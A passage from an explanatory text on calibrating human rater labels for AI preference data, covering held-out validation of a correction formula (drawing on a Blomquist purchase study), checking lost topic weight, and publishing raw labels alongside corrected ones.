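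With 200 raters in each group, the 0.61 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the prediction could be from 46% to 65%. The developer should estimate the correction from many pairs and leave the labels unchanged if the correction's margin of error includes zero.

The developer should then test the correction on topics that weren't used to fit it. Blomquist and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts whether a person will really buy, based on how certain she is and the share of people who say yes at that price. The data came from 118 people who had said yes to chocolates, sunglasses or the lipid program. When applied to the other two health programs, the formula removed 53% of the gap between hypothetical and real purchases for diabetes and 69% for asthma. A correction for laptop advice may likewise work only partly for advice about phones, and not at all for advice about medicine. If the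 corrected labels don't predict the new benchmark judgments better than the raw labels do, the developer should use the raw ones.

The developer should also repeat the scope test on the corrected scores and check how much weight each topic has lost. A correction has failed if it improves average accuracy by giving almost no weight to the most contested topics.

Finally, the developer should publish the raw labels next to the corrected ones, with the raters' confidence, any AI judge's estimates, the values of the anchors and the benchmark results. Someone who disagrees about how many days of illness a leaked record is worth can then recalculate the scores. If the developer publishes only the corrected labels, nobody else can separate what the raters said from what the developer assumed.
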